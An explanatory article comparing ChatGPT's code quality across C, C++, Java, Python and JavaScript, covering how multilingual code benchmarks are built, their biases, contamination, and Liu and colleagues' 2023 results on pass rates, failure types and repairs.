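# Does ChatGPT write better code in some programming languages than in others?

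## What it means for code to be better in one language

ChatGPT can write code in almost any programming language, but researchers who compare its work across languages have concentrated on Python, C, C++, Java and JavaScript. A ranking of these languages is hard to interpret because "better" may refer to whether a program works, whether an attacker could abuse it or whether a colleague could read it, and because the languages themselves differ in ways that would affect anyone's programs.

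### How a language model writes code

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned which pieces of text tend to follow others by training on a very large body of text, much of it source code. The model receives the user's request, or prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early case, in which OpenAI trained a model named Codex on 159 gigabytes of public Python files. The researchers gave Codex the first line of a function and a short description of its purpose, and let it produce tokens until it began something new.

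Because the output is partly random, the same prompt can yield a working program on the first try and a broken one on the second. This basic procedure doesn't include running the code, but many newer systems add that step by using an agent, which is a model with tools that let it run its program, read the error messages and revise. In both setups, the language the prompt asks for is called the target language, and a researcher can change it while leaving the rest of the prompt nearly the same.

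A statement such as "ChatGPT is weak in C" means little without a model and a date, because the name "ChatGPT" has covered a long series of models. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared the five languages using GPT-3.5. Later comparisons used GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. OpenAI has since withdrawn all of these from the chatbot. Its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026 (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). The name can also refer to different models on the same day. In October 2026, paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats, while users of the free version and the Go plan got GPT-6 Luna, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI发布GPT-6*, 2026).

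### Five languages and three differences

A computer's processor executes machine code, so the text that people write in a programming language has to be turned into instructions it can carry out. C and C++ are compiled languages, which means that a program called a compiler translates the whole text in advance, unless it finds certain mistakes. Python and JavaScript are usually described as interpreted, because another program reads the text and carries it out directly, though modern JavaScript systems also compile parts of it while the program runs. Java falls in between, because its compiler produces an intermediate form, called bytecode, that another program then runs.

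The second difference is when a language checks types. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. C, C++ and Java check most types before the program runs, while Python and JavaScript check them as it runs.

The languages also differ in who manages memory. A program must reserve space for its data and release it afterwards. In C, the programmer does both, using `malloc` and `free`. JavaScript does both automatically, as MDN's *Memory management* explains, and so do Python and Java. C++ leaves this to the programmer but supplies ready-made containers that handle much of it.

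| Language | Route to execution | Type checks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | compiler, to machine code | before running | by hand |
| C++ | compiler, to machine code | before running | by hand, with library help |
| Java | compiler, to bytecode | mostly before running | automatic |
| Python | interpreter | while running | automatic |
| JavaScript | interpreter, with some compiling on the fly | while running | automatic |

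A small task makes the differences visible. One of the problems that Chen and colleagues set their model was to take a list of numbers and return a list in which each number is larger by one. In Python the answer is a single line inside a function:

```python
def incr_list(l):
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

A reasonable version in C looks like this:

```c
#include <stdlib.h>

int *incr_list(const int *l, size_t n) {
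    int *out = malloc(n * sizeof *out);
    if (out == NULL) return NULL;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        out[i] = l[i] + 1;
    return out;  /* the caller must free this */
}
```

The idea is identical, but the C programmer has more to get right. A Python list stores its own length, whereas the C function receives only the address where the numbers begin, so the length `n` has to be passed separately. The function must also reserve memory for the result, check that it got the memory, and leave other code to release it. If the programmer writes `i <= n` instead of `i < n`, the loop runs once too often and writes a number just past the end of the reserved space. The compiler will normally accept this, and the program may still return the right answer until the extra write overwrites something important. That mistake isn't possible in the Python version. Liu and colleagues show a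 C program from ChatGPT with a similar error. It reserved the wrong amount of memory for one of its results and failed when it ran.

C catches some mistakes earlier than Python does. If either function is given a list of words instead of numbers, the Python version starts normally and stops with an error only when it reaches the addition, while a C compiler flags the mismatch before the program can run. Similarly, a misspelt variable name prevents a C program from compiling, but in Python it causes an error only if the run reaches that line. A table of "compile errors" by language therefore compares checks of unequal strictness, and Python will look good in it partly because its check before the run covers little beyond syntax.

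### Working, secure, understandable

Researchers most often judge code by whether it works, which they check by running it on tests. A test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. For the task above, a program given the list 1, 2, 3 should return 2, 3, 4. Chen and colleagues argued for this method over the older one of scoring a program by its resemblance to a reference solution, because two correct programs can look entirely different. They wrote 164 Python problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and published them as HumanEval.

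The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with one generated program. A single try is a noisy measurement, so researchers often generate many programs per problem and average. If a model writes *n* programs for a problem and *c* of them pass every test, its pass@1 on that problem is simply *c*/*n*. This is a special case of a general formula that Chen and colleagues gave for pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* programs is right:

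pass@k = 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*)

The fraction is the probability that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* are all failures, and the final score is the average over all problems. The score depends heavily on the number of tries. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. An average also doesn't show how much a model's success varies between problems. On three problems that Chen and colleagues show in full, the chance that a single program from Codex would pass was 90%, 17% and 0.5%, for a mean of about 36%.

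Test scores have two weaknesses. First, they depend on the quality of the tests, as *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out. For example, a function that always returned 2, 3, 4 would pass the single test mentioned above. Second, not all scores use pass@1. *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code* (Kharma, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which compared Python, Java, C++ and C, scored each program by the proportion of its tests that it passed. A program that passes nine tests out of ten scores 90% on that scale but zero under pass@1, so the paper's figures will look higher than those of a study that uses pass@1, even if the models are equally good.

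A program can pass every test and still be dangerous. For example, a login page might insert whatever name a visitor types directly into a database command. This works for ordinary names, but a visitor who types a fragment of database code may be able to read or delete other people's records. Ordinary tests rarely cover this case, so security researchers use static analysis tools, of which CodeQL and SonarQube are two widely used examples. These tools inspect code without running it and look for known dangerous patterns, such as outside input that reaches a database command unchecked. They can miss vulnerabilities, so a clean report means only that they found none of those patterns. They also raise false alarms. Because of both kinds of error, Kharma and colleagues reviewed the reported vulnerabilities by hand.

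Researchers classify these flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software weakness. The login page has CWE-89, SQL injection. A password written into the program text is CWE-259. The C loop that runs once too often has CWE-787, an out-of-bounds write. Some weaknesses are more likely in some languages than in others. A careless programmer can leave a password in code in any of the five languages, but an out-of-bounds write is a constant hazard in C and C++ and close to impossible in ordinary Python code. The result of a comparison that adds up all weaknesses therefore depends on which ones the researchers chose to look for.

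Understandability is the hardest of these qualities to measure. Someone other than the author usually has to read a program, find its faults or extend it, and the person responsible for generated code may not have written any of it. Most studies approximate understandability by counting features of the code, such as its length and number of branches. A program can easily have some of these qualities and lack others. The login page works, and its code might be very clear, but it can still fall short on another quality.

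### Three questions that look like one

When a study reports that a model "does better" in Python than in C, the claim might be that the model solves more tasks in Python. Comparing pass@1 on the same tasks in both languages would test this, but pass@1 measures only success. The model could solve as many tasks in C and still write programs with more security holes.

Alternatively, the claim might be that the Python code is better in absolute terms, meaning that a Python program is less likely to contain a serious flaw, whatever the reason. In that case, part of the advantage comes from the language itself. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), a notice from the American cybersecurity agency, calls the adoption of memory-safe languages the most comprehensive remedy for memory flaws, and that advice applies whether a person or a model writes the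 code. The absence of out-of-bounds writes in a model's Python programs is not evidence of the model's skill, because Python normally prevents them.

The strictest test is whether the gap between the languages is larger for the model than for people. In a hypothetical example, 30% of a model's C programs and 10% of its Python programs contain a serious flaw, a gap of 20 percentage points. If human programmers given the same tasks produce such flaws in 32% of their C programs and 12% of their Python programs, their gap is also 20 points, and the model has no special trouble with C. If the human figures are 15% and 10%, the human gap is 5 points, and something about the model must explain the other 15.

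Evidence on this last point is scarce because it requires human and generated programs for the same tasks in at least two languages. Liu and colleagues give the success rates of human users on their problems, but not separately for each language. Kharma and colleagues review several earlier comparisons with human code, including one by Sandoval and colleagues that, in their summary, found 10% more vulnerabilities in C code from a model. A result for C alone cannot show whether the difference between model and human code would be smaller in Python. Program length is a simpler measure, but it has the same problem. For the 200 tasks that Kharma and colleagues set, GPT-4o wrote 2,906 lines of Python and 5,926 lines of C. Programmers who know both languages would expect the C to be longer, but without human solutions to the same tasks, there is no way to tell whether a ratio of two to one is normal.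 Even human solutions would be hard to compare across languages, since the people who choose to write C are not the same people who choose Python, and may be more experienced.

How to compare languages depends on the purpose of the comparison. A user who is free to choose a language for a new project cares about the quality of the finished code, including whatever the language contributes. If Python programs are safer because Python manages memory, that is a good reason to ask for Python. A researcher studying the model has to separate out the language's effect, or may learn only that C is a difficult language.

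Users also care about things a success rate doesn't measure, such as cost. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5, as agents on 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Accuracy hardly depended on the language, except that Gemma did much worse in OCaml. But OCaml took between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many output tokens as Python on the same problems. The difference between Java and Python varied by model, from about a third more tokens for Java with GLM-5.2 to no reliable difference with Gemma. Developers who use these models through a programming interface pay for tokens, so they have a reason to prefer Python even when a model is about as accurate in OCaml.

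Many users can't choose the language. Code for a small device often has to be in C, and code that runs in a web page is usually in JavaScript. A ranking of languages is of little use to these users. The rate of failures and flaws in the language they need is more useful, because it helps them plan how much checking to do.

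## Giving the model the same task in every language

If a model solves one set of problems in Python and a different set in C, nobody can tell whether a gap between its scores comes from the languages or from the problems. Researchers therefore try to use parallel tasks, meaning the same problems with equivalent tests in every target language. The more closely the tasks match, the more of the remaining gap researchers can treat as a language effect, meaning a difference due to the target language rather than the tasks, the tools or chance.

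It is hard to give a model the same task in every language because most ways of presenting a problem suit some languages better than others. Researchers have used four designs. Computing the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, can illustrate the first three. There are 10 ways to choose 2 things from 5, so a correct program given 5 and 2 should produce 10.

### A signature for each language

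LeetCode is a website where programmers practise on short problems. Its online judge runs every submitted program on a set of hidden tests. For each problem the site supplies a signature in each language, which is the opening of a function. It fixes the function's name, its inputs and usually their types. In LeetCode's style, the binomial problem would open like this in Python:

```python
class Solution:
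    def binomialCoeff(self, n: int, k: int) -> int:
```

and like this in C:

```c
int binomialCoeff(int n, int k) {
```

Liu and colleagues used this design to compare five languages. Each prompt contained the problem description, example inputs and outputs, the signature, and a command to write the code in a given language. Only the signature and the command changed with the language. With 728 problems and five languages, they needed 3,640 prompts, and they sent each problem in a separate conversation so that one answer couldn't influence the next.

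The design keeps the problems the same, and therefore their difficulty. It doesn't keep the signatures equally demanding. The two above are about equal, since both take two numbers and return one, but the balance changes when the answer is a list. One LeetCode problem asks for a function that rearranges a table of numbers into *r* rows and *c* columns. In Python the function takes three inputs (the table, *r* and *c*) and returns the new table. The C version has seven:

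```c
int** matrixReshape(
    int** mat, int matSize, int* matColSize,   /* old table and its size */
    int r, int c,                              /* shape of the new table */
    int* returnSize, int** returnColumnSizes)  /* for the function to fill in */
```

C arrays don't store their length, so the caller has to supply the size of the old table, and the function has to report the size of the new one. The last two inputs are pointers, or memory addresses, where the function must store the number of rows and a list of their lengths.

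The faulty C program from Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier was ChatGPT's answer to this problem. It reserved space for only one row length, however many rows there were. A LeetCode score for C partly measures how well the model handles LeetCode's way of returning arrays, though the signature creates the same extra work for human programmers who use C there.

### Signatures and tests translated by program

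Many of the best-known test sets exist only in Python, including HumanEval and a collection of basic exercises called MBPP. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translated both into 18 other languages. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues, 2022) converted the same two sets, along with a set of math problems, into a dozen languages. Its version of MBPP is called MBXP, where the X stands for any language.

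The model writes the body of the function, so both groups of researchers had to translate only the signature, the tests, the description and, for some languages, the types. This is easier than translating arbitrary programs from one language to another. Cassano and colleagues did it with about 200 lines of code per language.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues demonstrate the method on the binomial problem. The Python original has a signature without types, and one of its tests is a single line:

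```python
def binomial_coeff(n, k):
    ...

assert binomial_coeff(5, 2) == 10
```

Java requires types, so the translation program looks at the values in the tests. Both inputs and the answer are whole numbers, and it writes `int` for all three. (If the tests give an input as a whole number in one place and a decimal in another, it picks the more general type.) It then puts the function inside a class, as Java demands, and changes the name to suit Java's customs:

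```java
class BinomialCoeff {
    /** the description, now asking for a Java function */
    public static int binomialCoeff(int n, int k) {
```

The one-line test becomes a small program that calls the function, compares the result with 10 and raises an error if they differ.

A program can do this in seconds for hundreds of problems, but the results still reflect Python's design. Perl has no separate true and false values, so `True` and `False` in the Python description become 1 and an empty string in the Perl version. Python's `==` compares two lists item by item, while a JavaScript test needs a library function to do the same. Five HumanEval problems use types such as `Any`, which stands for a value of any kind and has no counterpart in C++ or Rust. Cassano and colleagues dropped such problems for the languages that couldn't express them, so the problem sets for different languages differ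 by a few problems. They left out C because it lacks natural equivalents of Python's data types. MBXP doesn't include C either.

A language's lack of a built-in type may matter less than one would expect. Cassano and colleagues grouped the HumanEval problems by the Python types involved and found that many languages had low scores on problems with tuples, which are fixed groups of values such as a pair. Java, which has no built-in tuple, was one of them, but JavaScript has none either and scored well. Across all languages, the types involved in a problem had no statistically significant effect.

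A less obvious problem is that number types differ between languages. Python's integers have no fixed maximum, whereas a Java `int` can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose a test asked for the number of ways to choose 20 things from 40, which is 137,846,528,820. No Java program with the signature above could return that answer, so every attempt would fail regardless of the model's ability.

A test with 30 and 15 would be fair, unlike the first test, where the signature rules out any correct answer. The answer here, 155,117,520, fits in an `int`. But a common way to compute it, which Athiwaratkun and colleagues use in their Java solution, is a loop that multiplies and then divides at each step. In the last step the product reaches 2,326,762,800, which is too large for an `int`, and with ordinary `int` arithmetic the function returns a negative number. The same loop in Python gives the right answer.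 It would be fair to count the Java failure against the model, because a careful Java programmer would have used a larger type for the intermediate result.

The choice of Python problems to translate can also change the ranking. Cassano and colleagues translated two sets, HumanEval and MBPP, with the same method and tested a later version of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model, on both. On HumanEval, it did about as well in C++, JavaScript, Scala and TypeScript as in Python, but on MBPP it did significantly better in Python than in every other language. The researchers suspect that one cause is that most HumanEval descriptions include examples of correct output, while the MBPP ones don't. When they removed these examples from HumanEval, Codex's scores fell in several languages.

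### Programs that read and print

The third design needs no signatures because the model writes a complete program that reads its input as text and prints its answer as text, as in many programming contests. The binomial test becomes an input of `5 2` and an expected output of `10`, and that pair works unchanged in any language. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) used this format to set the same contest problems in twelve languages, and converted LeetCode problems to it. C isn't among the twelve, although the format would work for it too.

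There are no types to translate here and no pointers to fill in. Instead, each program has to turn text into numbers, and that takes more work in some languages than in others. In Python, one short line is enough:

```python
n, k = map(int, input().split())
```

Reading two numbers in C is about as brief, with `scanf("%d %d", &n, &k)`. JavaScript has no built-in command that simple, so the program has to read all the input, split it and convert the pieces. Lists make the difference larger. In the converted LeetCode problems, a list is given as a line such as `3 2 2`, with no count in front of it. The Python approach above handles a list of any length, but a C++ program has to read the whole line and then split it.

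Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may make the task harder in some languages than in others, and that a model may fail because it misreads the format rather than because it can't solve the problem. The design also excludes problems with several correct answers, because comparing a program's output with one expected output would reject some correct programs.

### Different problems for different languages

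Some researchers have stopped giving models the same tasks in every language. Problems translated from Python reflect what Python programmers would think to ask, so they won't show whether a model can do what people actually use another language for. For *McEval*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024) had ten software developers write new problems in 40 languages, about 50 for each. The languages include C, as well as formats such as HTML that no translated Python exercise would fit.

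The price is that a difference in scores may now reflect a difference in difficulty. Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a model is equally good in two languages and in both solves 90% of easy problems, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. The only difference is in the mix of 100 problems that each language happens to have:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
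| Share solved in either language | 90% | 50% | 10% | |
| Problems in language A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 62% |
| Problems in language B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 38% |

In language A the model solves 45 easy problems, 15 medium and 2 hard, for a total of 62. In language B it solves 18, 15 and 5, for a total of 38. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the mix of easy, medium and hard problems in each language, but a reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the model is much better in language A. Other mixes could hide a real language effect.

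If the problems have difficulty labels, researchers can easily correct for differences in difficulty by reporting the scores for each level separately or recalculating both totals for a common mix. With the ratio Liu and colleagues used, one easy and one hard problem for every two medium ones, both languages score 50%. Statistical methods can also adjust for difficulty. But these methods work only if "medium" means the same in both languages. McEval's developers assigned the labels themselves, based on the complexity of the algorithm and what the program had to do, and at least two people judged each problem. Even this careful process can't guarantee that a medium problem in C is as hard as a medium problem in Python.

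| Design | Same problems in each language? | What can still favour a language |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode signatures | yes | extra inputs and pointers in C |
| Translated functions | nearly | types and number sizes taken from Python |
| Reading and printing | yes | ease of handling text |
| Separate sets | no | the difficulty of the problems |

### Is Elixir the best language for AI?

A popular claim about Elixir, a language used mostly for web services, shows why the last row of the table matters. Dashbit, a company that builds tools for Elixir, makes the claim in *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*. The article relies on *AutoCodeBench* (2025), in which Chou, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested more than 30 models in 20 languages. Of the Elixir problems, 97.5% were solved by at least one model, the highest share for any language. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model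 from May 2025, solved 80.3% by itself, compared with 74.9% in C# and 72.5% in Kotlin.

Dashbit attributes this to the language. Data in Elixir doesn't change once a program has created it, so a reader, or a model, can understand one part of a program without checking whether another part might alter its data. Dashbit also cites Elixir's good documentation and its stability, which keeps ten-year-old code valid as training material. These hypotheses are reasonable and the figures are correct, but the article doesn't discuss where the problems came from.

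Chou and colleagues produced their 3,920 problems almost entirely by machine, starting with the solutions. For six languages (Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek turned pieces of real code into complete solutions and wrote test inputs. Software ran the solutions to record the correct outputs, and the model then wrote a problem description to match. For the other fourteen languages, the researchers had a model translate problems they hadn't used. The Elixir problems were translated from Python problems that aren't in the Python set. Claude Opus 4 was therefore tested on different problems when it scored 40.3% in Python and twice that in Elixir.

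The researchers then filtered out problems that were too easy. They had a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, try each problem ten times, and they discarded any that it solved every time. This removed about a quarter of the Python problems. The filter only works if the weaker model is good at the language. If the model has a 98% chance of solving an easy problem in Python on each try, the chance that it succeeds all ten times is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and the problem will probably be discarded. If its chance in Elixir is only 70% per try, the chance of ten successes is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and the same easy problem will almost certainly stay. A strong model will later solve it easily and earn a high score in Elixir.

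These percentages are invented, but Chou and colleagues offer the same explanation for their own results. The best models did much worse in popular languages than in less common ones. The researchers think this is likely because the weaker model failed to remove the simple problems in the less common languages. This can't fully explain the scores, because C#, which came second, is a popular language, and PHP, whose problems were also translations, had Claude's lowest score.

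Chou and colleagues also made a smaller version of the test by dropping problems that almost no model had solved and then favouring those that relatively few had. It kept only 61 of the 198 Elixir problems. On this version, Claude Opus 4 scored 65.6% in Elixir, which ranked ninth out of 20 languages, and Elixir's lead over Python shrank from 40 points to about 9. Elixir still came first for OpenAI's o4-mini. But the selection could hide a real advantage for Elixir. If Elixir is easier for models, more of them will have solved each Elixir problem, and the selection will have removed the problems that showed the advantage.

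The sets may also differ in quality. Human reviewers checked the problems in the six original languages and judged only 83.5% of the Python ones valid. The most common fault was an incomplete description, such as one that omits a function name the tests require. The Elixir problems had no such human review, but since some model solved 97.5% of them, few can be impossible. Part of Python's low score may therefore come from faulty Python problems.

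The Tencent results leave open whether Elixir is the best language for AI. Every Elixir problem has a Python original, so the researchers could learn more by running the same models on those originals. If the scores were equally high, the problems rather than the language would explain the high Elixir scores.

### Running conditions

Even with identical problems, the result depends on how researchers word the prompts and run the programs. Cassano and colleagues tried several small changes to the prompts they gave Codex. Putting the description in a multi-line comment instead of a series of single-line comments raised the score by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 in PHP. In Perl, a function receives its inputs as one unnamed list, and the prompt normally included lines that named them. Without those lines, the score fell by 8 points. A gap of a few points between two languages may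 therefore be due more to the prompts than to the languages, so a study should publish its prompts in full.

The version of a language determines which standard library functions a program can use. Python 3.8 added `math.comb`, which solves the binomial problem in a single call, so a program that uses it fails on older versions. C and Java have no such function in their standard libraries, so a model has to write out the calculation. This is a benefit of Python for users, but a researcher testing how well the model can devise an algorithm might prefer problems that no library solves. Ivanova and colleagues report the versions they used, including GCC 13 for C++, OpenJDK 21 for Java and CPython 3.11 for Python, which lets others repeat the test.

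Compiler settings can determine whether an error counts as a failure. If a researcher compiles a C program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects accesses outside the reserved memory, the program stops at the first one with a message such as "heap-buffer-overflow". Liu and colleagues report this error for the table-rearranging program. The same code might have passed under ordinary settings, so two studies could find different failure rates for identical C programs if only one used the tool.

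Time limits mostly affect the slower languages. Ivanova and colleagues allow six seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory per test in every language. Athiwaratkun and colleagues print a Python solution to the binomial problem that is correct but wasteful, because the function calls itself twice at almost every step. For 30 and 15, it makes about 310 million calls. A compiled C version of the same method can finish in a second or so, while Python's usual interpreter would run well past the six-second limit. An equal limit therefore favors fast languages, and a longer one for Python would make the comparison depend more on the method and less on speed. Either choice is defensible as long as the study states it and counts programs that ran out of time separately from those that gave wrong answers.

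### Problems the model has seen before

The last condition to report is when the problems were released, because a model's training data may already contain them or their solutions, which researchers call contamination. The model can then score well by recalling answers, so its score will overstate how well it can solve new problems. Liu and colleagues found signs of this when they compared a sample of ChatGPT's programs with published solutions. None was an exact copy, but six of the programs for older problems differed from a published solution only in the names they used.

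To avoid testing a model on problems it saw in training, researchers usually choose problems that appeared after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Liu and colleagues divided their problems at 1 January 2022 for this reason. Because a new problem can still be an old one in different words, they also examined 142 pairs of old and new problems that LeetCode lists as similar, and found no mere rewordings.

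Uneven contamination can distort a comparison of languages. If the web holds many Python solutions to a problem and few in C, the model may reproduce a memorized solution in Python but have to work one out in C, and the gap in scores will look like an effect of the language. Translated test sets seem to offer a way to detect this. HumanEval's Python solutions may have been in Codex's training data, but the versions in other languages were new in 2022. Codex did as well in some of those languages as in Python, so Cassano and colleagues argued that contamination had probably made little difference.

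That argument is weaker if a remembered Python solution also helps a model in other languages. In an experiment by Athiwaratkun and colleagues, a model trained only on Java solved 20% of the problems at the first attempt, and 36% when the prompt included a correct solution in Python. A model that has memorised the solution, but doesn't have it in the prompt, may benefit less. Still, it may well be able to use that solution in another language, so equal scores don't prove that contamination is absent, because it may have raised all of them.

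## Testing whether the code works: ChatGPT in five languages in 2023

The most detailed comparison of ChatGPT's code in these five languages dates from 2023, so its scores are for a model that ChatGPT no longer offers. Liu and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and left its temperature at 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model nearly always picks the most probable one. OpenAI limited the rate of requests, so the researchers sent each prompt only once. Their accepted rates, meaning the share of programs that passed every LeetCode test, are therefore pass@1 scores, which are based on one try per problem.

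The study used all 354 algorithm problems that LeetCode had added since 1 January 2022 and a random 374 of the 1,624 older ones, with the same mix of difficulty. Only the older problems could have been in the model's training data, which ended in 2021. LeetCode's judge gave each program one of five results: accepted, wrong answer, compile error, runtime error (a crash while running) or time limit exceeded. The judge stops at the first failed test, so a program with several faults still gets only one result.

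### Accepted rates

| Target language | Older problems | Newer problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 47.24% | 15.38% | 31.28% |
| C++ | 68.63% | 19.37% | 44.75% |
| Java | 76.37% | 20.17% | 48.74% |
| Python | 75.35% | 23.93% | 50.00% |
| JavaScript | 74.44% | 22.51% | 48.80% |

C comes last in both periods. Java leads on the older problems and Python on the newer ones, but on the older problems one percentage point is fewer than four programs, so the order of Java, Python and JavaScript there means little. Liu and colleagues ran significance tests on the differences between periods and between difficulty levels, but report none for the differences between languages. (C's overall figure should probably be about 31.6%, because the five results they list for C add up to only 99.7%.)

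The age of the problem mattered far more than the language. The average accepted rate fell from 68% on older problems to 20% on newer ones. The newer problems don't appear to have been harder for LeetCode's human users. Among the problems that ChatGPT failed, the average acceptance rate for human submissions was 47% for the older ones and 48% for the newer ones. Among those it solved, the human rate was 55% for the older ones and 66% for the newer ones. ChatGPT therefore probably owed much of its success on the older problems to its training data.

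Uneven contamination may also have contributed to C's low score, but it can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the gap between C and Python should have closed on newer problems, which the model had never seen. The gap did shrink from 28 percentage points to about 9, but all the scores were much lower on those problems. The relative gap hardly changed, with C's accepted rate at 63% of Python's on older problems and 64% on newer ones.

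The split by difficulty shows where the languages differ most:

| Target language | Older: easy | Older: medium | Older: hard | Newer: easy | Newer: medium | Newer: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 76.3% | 46.5% | 18.3% | 48.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| C++ | 89.2% | 70.6% | 42.6% | 51.1% | 13.4% | 0% |
| Java | 94.1% | 78.2% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Python | 96.0% | 79.1% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 18.1% | 2.2% |
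| JavaScript | 93.1% | 80.5% | 42.2% | 55.1% | 17.0% | 1.1% |

On newer easy problems, C was only one or two points behind Java and C++. On newer medium problems, ChatGPT succeeded about three times as often in Python as in C. It solved two of the newer hard problems in Python, one in JavaScript and none in C, C++ or Java, which is too few to compare the languages.

Success on a problem in one language also did not reliably predict success in the others. Liu and colleagues found that, among newer problems ChatGPT had solved in at least one language, it typically solved the medium ones in no more than half of the five languages and the easy ones in at least 60%. Some of this variation is due to chance, since the model had only one try in each language.

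### How the programs failed

The other four results show why C did so badly. These figures cover all the problems:

| Target language | Wrong answer | Compile error | Runtime error | Time limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 34.6% | 21.9% | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| C++ | 34.0% | 14.0% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Java | 37.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Python | 38.1% | none | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| JavaScript | 41.6% | none | 5.6% | 3.9% |

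Wrong answers were the most common failure in every language, and C had no more of them than the other languages. But 31% of the C programs didn't compile or crashed, compared with 18% in C++, 10% in Java and about 6% in Python and JavaScript. ChatGPT's reasoning may still have been worse in C, because programs that don't compile can't be tested, and some of them would have given wrong answers if they had run.

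Most wrong answers had little to do with the target language. Two graduate students examined 157 wrong programs that ChatGPT had written for 50 problems. In 62 of them, ChatGPT had used an algorithm that didn't suit the problem, and another 51 needed changes to more than five lines in several places. Even the small mistakes were often possible in any language. One easy problem asks for the category of a box, which is "Both" if the box is bulky and heavy. ChatGPT's C program stored a single label and then checked whether it was equal to both "Bulky" and "Heavy", which can never be true.

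Many of the compile errors weren't mistakes in C, C++ or Java. Liu and colleagues mention 312 programs with compile errors in their text, but their classification adds up to 314. In 159 of these, about half, ChatGPT had returned the signature with an empty function body, so there was no solution to judge. Another 44 broke LeetCode's own rules. For example, 29 programs contained a function called `main`, where a complete C or C++ program starts. LeetCode supplies its own `main` to run the tests, and a program can't have two. Twelve programs changed the name of the required function. A few of the wrong names belonged to older LeetCode problems, which is another sign that the model drew on solutions from its training data.

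That leaves 111 errors that would have stopped the program anywhere. The largest group, with 46 programs, called functions that they had never declared, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to confusion between C and C++. The two languages look alike, but C++ comes with many ready-made functions that C lacks. In one program that was supposed to be in C, ChatGPT began with these lines:

```c
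#include <cstring>
#include <algorithm>
```

Both are C++ headers, files that list the available library functions for a compiler, and a C compiler can't find them. Only six errors were plain syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

The 194 runtime errors also depended on the language. In 105 of them the program had used a position outside an array or a block of memory, or had produced a number too large for its type. Most of these were in C, C++ and Java. In Python and JavaScript, the most common crash was a type error, in which a program applies an operation to the wrong kind of value. One Python program had to find out whether each digit of a number was odd or even. It had turned the number into text, and then calculated the remainder with an expression like this:

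```python
num_str[i] % 2
```

Python stops here because it doesn't do arithmetic on text. The same expression would work in the other four languages. JavaScript converts the character `"7"` into the number 7, while C, C++ and Java use its character code, 55, which is also odd. But Python isn't always stricter, since its whole numbers can't overflow.

### What the empty functions do to the gap for C

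If most of the 159 empty functions were in C, the low score for C might be a poor measure of how well ChatGPT writes it. Liu and colleagues don't report how many were in each language, but their percentages correspond to about 156 compile errors in C, 101 in C++ and 55 in Java. C could therefore have had nearly all of the empty functions or almost none.

If every compile error in C was an empty function, leaving out those 156 programs would raise C's accepted rate from 32% (about 225 of 713) to 40% (about 225 of 557), while C++ would stay at 45%. If instead nearly all the empty functions were in C++ and Java, leaving them out would raise C++ to 52% and Java to 53%, while C would stay at 32%. C comes last in both cases, but the gap between C and C++ could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 points. The errors caused by LeetCode's rules don't change this range, because the first case already leaves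 out every compile error in C.

A rerun of 18 problems provides some evidence but is too small to settle the matter. Four C programs, eight C++ programs and six Java programs appear to be empty.

Whether to leave out the empty functions is also debatable. All but seven were answers to medium or hard problems, where a real attempt would often have failed too, so the adjusted rates are probably too generous. The original rates are the right ones for a user, because an empty function leaves them without a working program, whatever the reason. But those rates combine empty functions with failed attempts, which makes them less useful to a researcher who wants to know how well the model handles C.

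### Asking ChatGPT to repair its programs

Liu and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to correct its failures. They sent it the problem, the faulty program and the judge's error message, and if the new program failed as well, they replied with the new message, for up to five rounds. For wrong answers they used the sample of 157 programs. For the other failures they tried nearly all the programs except the empty functions. The table counts only repairs that went on to pass every test:

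| Target language | Wrong answers | Compile errors | Runtime errors | Time limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 of 22 | 30 | 23 | 9 of 20 |
| C++ | 4 of 29 | 7 | 12 | 5 of 23 |
| Java | 3 of 33 | 3 | 2 | 10 of 26 |
| Python | 7 of 32 | none to repair | 10 | 10 of 42 |
| JavaScript | 10 of 41 | none to repair | 5 | 10 of 29 |

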